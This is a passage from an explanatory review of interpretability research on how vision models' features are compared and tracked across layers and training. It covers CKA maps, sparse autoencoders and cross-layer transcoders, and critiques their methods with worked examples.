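| Grass or cows | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Water | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Different latents active on the same images | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The three candidates look equally good on ordinary images. "Stripes" stays close to the ceiling in every column, so it is a strong candidate for a feature that both layers encode and both networks use in the same way. "Grass or cows" fails on the new images because it responds to grass in one layer and to cows in the other. "Water" is active on the same images in both layers, including the new ones, but removing it changes the two networks' outputs in unrelated ways. Both layers probably encode water, but one classifier might use it to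 recognise boats and the other to recognise fish.

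## What changes between the layers of a vision model

Early studies of depth in vision models compared whole layers. They computed CKA between every pair of layers in a network and plotted the scores as a square map, with the layers in order along both axes. Newer studies follow individual latents from layer to layer.

### Blocks of similar layers

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith made such maps for ResNets of many sizes in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020). In wide or deep networks, a large block of consecutive layers, mostly in the later stages, had nearly identical representations. The block appeared when a network was large relative to its training data, so even a narrow network could develop one if it trained on fewer images. It also appeared in networks without residual connections, so those connections can't fully explain it.

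Within the block, the same principal component accounted for most of the variance in every layer. Removing it nearly erased the block from the map. But networks trained from different random seeds had different dominant components, even though their layers outside the block were often similar.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small group of images whose values on it were orders of magnitude above the median. In one network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another network with the same design they had white backgrounds. Plain blue images, but not plain white ones, produced even larger activations in the first network.

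When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant images, the block disappeared in all three training runs of a 164-layer ResNet. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. Training with random colour changes also reduced the block.

A small calculation shows how so few images can have this effect. Suppose two layers share one direction, on which 1% of images have a value of 100 and the rest have 0. Each layer also has 60 other directions, each with a variance of one, that are uncorrelated with those in the other layer. The shared direction has a variance of 99, so linear CKA is 99²/(99² + 60), or 0.994. Removing the 1% of images reduces it to zero.

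A bright block in a map is therefore weak evidence that its layers encode the same features. Researchers still use these maps. *Loop to Look Better* (2026) computes CKA on a small set of images to choose which layers of an image encoder to run repeatedly. It also tests other choices of layers, which is a useful check because a few unusual images could produce the blocks.

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tested whether layers with similar activations also do similar work. They divided the layers of a vision transformer into a few consecutive groups, based on the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at different layers. They then trained a substitute network that replaces each group with a single block, applied repeatedly. The substitute had to reproduce the activations of every original layer as well as the output.

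The substitute recovered 96% of DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy with only two distinct blocks and 98% with three, as measured with a linear classifier. Swapping layers in DINOv2 itself destroyed its accuracy unless the layers were in the same group. Layers in the same group therefore process their input similarly in this model. They may still contain different features, because a block that runs five times changes its input each time.

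### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the layer-similarity maps of ResNets and vision transformers. The ResNet maps had distinct stages, with little similarity between early and late layers. The transformer maps were much more uniform, with far more similarity between early and late layers.

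They also found that the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the ResNet's upper half resembled about the next third. The final third of the transformer was less similar to all of the ResNet's layers.

One reason for the difference is attention, the operation that passes information between tokens. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, and even in the lowest layers some of them combine information from distant parts of the image. A convolutional layer can only combine neighbouring positions. Raghu and colleagues found that the lowest ResNet layers were most similar to the output of the transformer's most local heads, and that similarity fell steadily as the heads' range increased.

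Residual connections are another reason. For each layer, Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector arriving through the residual connection by the length of the vector the layer added to it. This ratio was much higher in the transformers than in a ResNet, so each transformer layer changed its input by a smaller proportion. The CLS token changed little in the first half of the network and more in the second, while the patch tokens did the opposite.

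They then trained transformers without residual connections in one block. The layers before that block had very little CKA similarity with the layers after it, yet accuracy fell by only 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. The information needed for classification must have passed through the block, so the low CKA doesn't show that the later layers had lost the earlier features.

### Features carried forward and features computed again

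A feature that appears in two layers of a transformer may have stayed in the residual stream the whole time, or a later block may have computed it again. If its direction d stays the same, its strength at layer 9 is

d·x_9 = d·x_3 + d·F_3(x_3) + d·F_4(x_4) + … + d·F_8(x_8)

where F_l(x_l) is what block l adds. If every term after the first is near zero, the residual connections have simply carried the feature forward. If block 5 adds −4 and block 7 adds +4, the network has erased the feature and written it again, but the total is the same. CKA, co-firing and cross-reconstruction can't tell these cases apart because they use only x_3 and x_9.

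This sum doesn't show what caused the feature, since block 7 may have written it only because it detected a trace of the feature in its input. Removing the feature at layer 3 and measuring its strength at layer 9 is a better test. But if the strength hardly changes, the blocks in between may be computing the feature from other information only because it was removed, so the result doesn't prove that they recompute it in normal use.

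*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) studies a transformer that applies one block repeatedly, with the same weights at every step. This could make such cases easier to examine, because a researcher can follow the same neurons and attention heads through the whole computation.

### Simple and complex features in a ResNet

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, asked how early in a network each feature becomes available. They extracted 10,000 features from the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, about five times as many as the layer has neurons. They then measured how well a linear probe, a simple predictor, could recover each feature from earlier layers. If I_l is the information that the probe recovers from layer l, and there are n layers, the feature's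 complexity is

K = 1 − (I_1 + I_2 + … + I_n)/n

For example, suppose the information has a maximum of 1 and there are four layers. A colour feature with values of 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1 has a complexity of 0.05. A whisker feature with values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 has a complexity of 0.65.

The simple features included sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features related to people had medium complexity, while ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

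Fel and colleagues traced the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex of these features through the network. At each block, they computed CKA between the features' final values and the activations arriving through the residual connection, then did the same for the activations the block added. After the third block, the residual connection already carried nearly all the information about the simple features. The complex features built up gradually in both sets of activations.

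CKA is a doubtful measure here because it also depends on a feature's strength. In the toy layer A* = (10·s1, s2, s3), one neuron is exactly s2, but the CKA between the layer and s2 alone is only 0.01. A feature that was present from the start and grew stronger would therefore look as if the network were gradually building it. The probes are better evidence that complex features become available late, although they can't show which blocks compute them.

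Complex features tended to appear later in training than simple ones, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. Fel and colleagues also found that the most important 1% of features, measured by their contribution to the classifier's output, became less complex as training went on. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features gradually settling into earlier layers.

But they extracted a new set of features at every epoch (one pass through the training data), so the most important 1% may not have been the same features each time. The network could have come to rely on different, simpler features without moving any feature to an earlier layer. Telling these explanations apart requires following individual features through training.

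### Following features through depth and training

Järve and colleagues attempted this with ViT-Tiny. They trained the network for 300 epochs on ImageNet, where it reached 72.55% accuracy, and separately on Mixed 10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. For each copy of the network saved during training, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the CLS token at each of the 12 layers. Every autoencoder had 960 latents, with 32 active on average.

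To follow a latent from one reference layer and epoch, they used these steps:

1. Record the latent's value on every test image.
2. Apply the same autoencoder to another layer or epoch, and correlate the latent's values there with the original ones. This is the transferred-dictionary score.
3. Correlate the original values with those of every latent in the other layer's own autoencoder, and keep the highest correlation. This is the best-match score.
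4. Keep the higher of the two scores, or zero if both are negative.
5. Repeat this for all the sampled layers and epochs, and discard scores that are no higher than half the latent's best score outside the reference point.
6. For each epoch, compute the average position of the layers that remain, giving slightly more weight to higher scores.

Both scores use Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. A latent's drift is its average layer near the end of its active period minus its average layer near the start. It counts as moved if its drift exceeds one layer. It counts as stable if its drift is below half a layer and at least 70% of its weighted activity is within one layer of its main position. Latents spread across many layers don't count as either.

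At most 4% of the latents from any one reference point moved to deeper layers. More moved to earlier layers, mainly in the first part of training. This was most common among latents from early layers on ImageNet and from later layers on Mixed 10. The average drift reached about 2.5 layers towards the input at the reference points with the strongest movement. Latents in the deeper layers stabilised first, and a larger share of them became stable.

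Features also became more specific to single classes during training. Järve and colleagues classified the active latents from selected epochs by the images that activated them. At epoch 1, 70 of 825 were specific to one ImageNet class, compared with 461 of 1,406 at epoch 300. They saw no notable relation between a latent's type and how it moved.

CKA between layer 8 after the first epoch and all other layers and epochs captured the general trend, but individual latents from that layer followed varied paths. Some stayed where they were, some moved, and others spread across layers.

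### How the scoring affects these results

Taking the higher of two scores makes the method less likely to miss a feature, because the maximum is low only if both the transferred dictionary and the best match fail. The transferred dictionary can fail because the feature's direction has changed, and the best match can fail because the second autoencoder didn't learn the feature.

An error in either score can also produce a false match. Related features are a bigger problem than chance correlations between unrelated latents, which are tiny with 50,000 test images, even for the best of 960. If a latent for beagles has no counterpart in another layer, its best match there may be a latent for hounds, and the method would treat the two as the same feature, appearing more weakly. The higher score may also come from the transferred dictionary at one layer and from the best match at the next, so a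 latent's path can combine two kinds of evidence.

The transferred dictionary also works best near the layer and epoch where it was trained, which pulls a latent's average position towards its reference layer at nearby epochs. At more distant epochs, the average may drift back towards the middle of the network because there are more layers there. This drift could make latents from the last layers appear to move earlier. But it can't easily explain the ImageNet results, because it would also make latents from the first layers appear to move deeper, and those latents moved the most in the opposite direction.

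The relative threshold is half of each latent's best score elsewhere, so a latent whose best score is 0.90 keeps only scores above 0.45, while one whose best score is 0.10 keeps every score above 0.05. Both can count equally in the percentages, although the second has hardly any match.

A small change in a correlation near the threshold can also make a latent appear to move. Suppose a latent's highest correlation is 0.90, at layer 4, and its only other correlation above the threshold is 0.46, at layer 8. The method weights each layer by the exponential of its correlation, which puts the average position at 5.6. If the second correlation falls by 0.02, to 0.44, the method discards it and the average drops to 4, so the latent appears to move 1.6 layers towards the input.

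The threshold may also contribute to the stability late in training. The network changes slowly by then, so a latent can have a very high score one epoch away from its reference point. That high score raises the threshold, which removes weaker matches in other layers and leaves the latent concentrated near its original position. Repeating the analysis with several fixed thresholds, and with each of the two scores separately, would show how much these choices affect the results.

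Järve and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their definitions of movement are partly subjective. Spearman correlation is sensitive to ties, and most of a sparse latent's values are tied at zero. The autoencoders may miss some features, and the method can only follow features that are linearly readable. The researchers studied only the CLS token in one architecture with supervised training, and they say that stronger claims would require several random seeds.

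The last limit matters especially here because part of a latent's apparent path may come from differences between the autoencoders' training runs. For now, the general tendency towards earlier layers is more credible than the exact percentages, partly because Fel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with linear probes in a ResNet.

### Which layers contribute to the final representation

Cross-layer transcoders address a different part of the problem, namely how earlier layers contribute to later ones. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* applies them to the image encoders of two CLIP models with 12 layers each, numbered 0 to 11. If z_i is the sparse code that the transcoder computes from the MLP's input at layer i, its prediction of the MLP's output at layer j is

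ŷ_j = z_0·W_(0→j) + z_1·W_(1→j) + … + z_j·W_(j→j)

Averaged over layers, the predictions had an R² between 0.85 and 0.95, depending on the model, the images and the sparsity rule. The researchers also replaced the real MLP outputs with the predictions and tested how well CLIP still classified images. The table gives the accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes for the model with larger patches, which scored 80.4% before the replacement.

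| Layers with replaced MLPs | CLS token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| 7–11 | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| 3–11 | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| 0–11 | 80.9% | 68.9% |

Replacing the outputs for the CLS token did no harm, but errors in the patch tokens built up when the replacement began in early layers.

Each term in the sum is one layer's contribution. The researchers scored each contribution by the share of the prediction that lies along it, so the scores for one target layer add up to 1. For patch tokens, each layer's own code accounted for most of its output. For the CLS token, the scores were spread over many layers, and several early layers scored as high as the last layer or higher.

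The scores were checked by removing contributions to the final layer's output. Removing the highest-scoring layer lowered accuracy on the ImageNet classes from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only the top four preserved it. The result was less clear on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where the full transcoder reached 61.3%. Keeping only the top four layers gave 60.0%, barely better than the 59.7% from removing the top one.

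These scores describe how the transcoder makes its prediction, which may differ from how CLIP computes the output. An MLP receives only its own layer's input, so that input must already contain everything the MLP uses. Ordinary transcoders, which use only the code from the same layer, did about as well when they replaced the MLPs. If residual connections keep a feature available at layers 2, 5 and 9, a cross-layer transcoder can take it from any of them, or take a third from each, and make the same prediction. The spread of credit for the CLS token may partly reflect this redundancy.

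The method also leaves out attention, which is how the CLS token gets information from the patches. Removing a feature from an early layer of CLIP itself would test more directly whether the final representation depends on that feature.

### Similar features in the branches of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, has no residual connections, so any feature that appears in successive layers must pass through the weights in between. Each of its later layers has parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the network joins their outputs.

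Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on each of five successive layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, and measured how much of each latent's decoder direction lay in each branch. In mixed4b and mixed4c, the branch with 5 × 5 filters contained similar features, such as features for animals facing left or right. In later layers, the features in that branch were more often specific to species.

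Bozoukov also traced a path through the network from latents for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b, to a more general animal latent in mixed4c, and then to latents for dogs' fur and legs in mixed4d. The similar features in mixed4b and mixed4c may come from a "copy gate", a set of weights that passes a feature on unchanged.

The evidence consists of selected examples, this one path, and two-dimensional plots of the decoder directions. Similar shapes in the plots don't show that individual features match, and one path can't establish a general pattern. Correlating the two layers' latents on the same images would test the claim directly, and comparing the 5 × 5 branch with the other branches would show whether the matches concentrate there. The study is still a useful reminder that layers can have similar features without a residual connection between them.

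### Other problems in comparing depths

Layers can have different spatial resolutions. In a ResNet, the grid of activation vectors shrinks from one stage to the next, so a 28 × 28 grid may have to be compared with a 7 × 7 grid. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of the larger grid makes the sizes match, but a curve detector that is active at only one position in a block then has a sixteenth of its original strength. Taking the maximum preserves the strength but can give the same value whether the block contains one curve or sixteen.

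A vision transformer keeps the same grid in every layer. Raghu and colleagues found that patch tokens in its final block were still most similar to their own parts of the image, while positions in a ResNet's final layers were much less distinct. Comparing patch tokens position by position is therefore reasonable in such a transformer, although each token also contains information from other parts of the image.

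The CLS token poses a different problem because it starts as the same vector for every image. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder and a linear classifier on this token at each of 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. In early layers, the token was very easy to reconstruct but almost useless for classification. A high reconstruction R² in those layers mostly reflects how little the token varies in ways that matter for recognising the image.

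Latents for broad categories appeared late. At layer 24, one latent responded to 7 kinds of bird, about 12% of the bird classes in ImageNet. By layer 36, there were 90 latents that each responded to every ImageNet class in a broader group, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

The patch tokens may have contained the relevant information in much earlier layers, which also affects how to read the results of Järve and colleagues. When a feature of the CLS token moves to an earlier layer during training, the network may be computing the feature sooner or only passing it from the patches to the CLS token sooner. Tracking both kinds of token would distinguish these explanations.

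Activation vectors can also grow longer with depth as more blocks add to the residual stream. Suppose a feature stays at a strength of 3 while the rest of the vector grows from length 4 to 9.5. If the researcher scales every vector to length one, as Järve and colleagues do, the feature's strength falls from 0.6 to 0.3. A sparse autoencoder might then drop it in favour of stronger features, so it would seem to disappear even though the network had kept it unchanged.

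A feature's share of the variance depends on the architecture too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained convolutional networks to classify several properties of the same images at once. In networks without residual connections, colour, the easiest property to learn, dominated the last spatial layer. ResNets were biased towards shape, although it was still the hardest property to learn. A feature may therefore account for little of the variance in one network and much of it in another, yet be equally available to both networks' classifiers.

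Finally, a feature can stop being linearly readable without being lost. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. An early layer has one direction for colour and another for shape. A later layer has a direction for colour and another that is active only for red squares and blue circles. Together, the later layer's two directions determine the shape exactly, but a linear probe for shape would have an R² of zero. A map of where shape is linearly detectable would show it vanishing between the two layers, although a small non-linear probe could still recover it perfectly.
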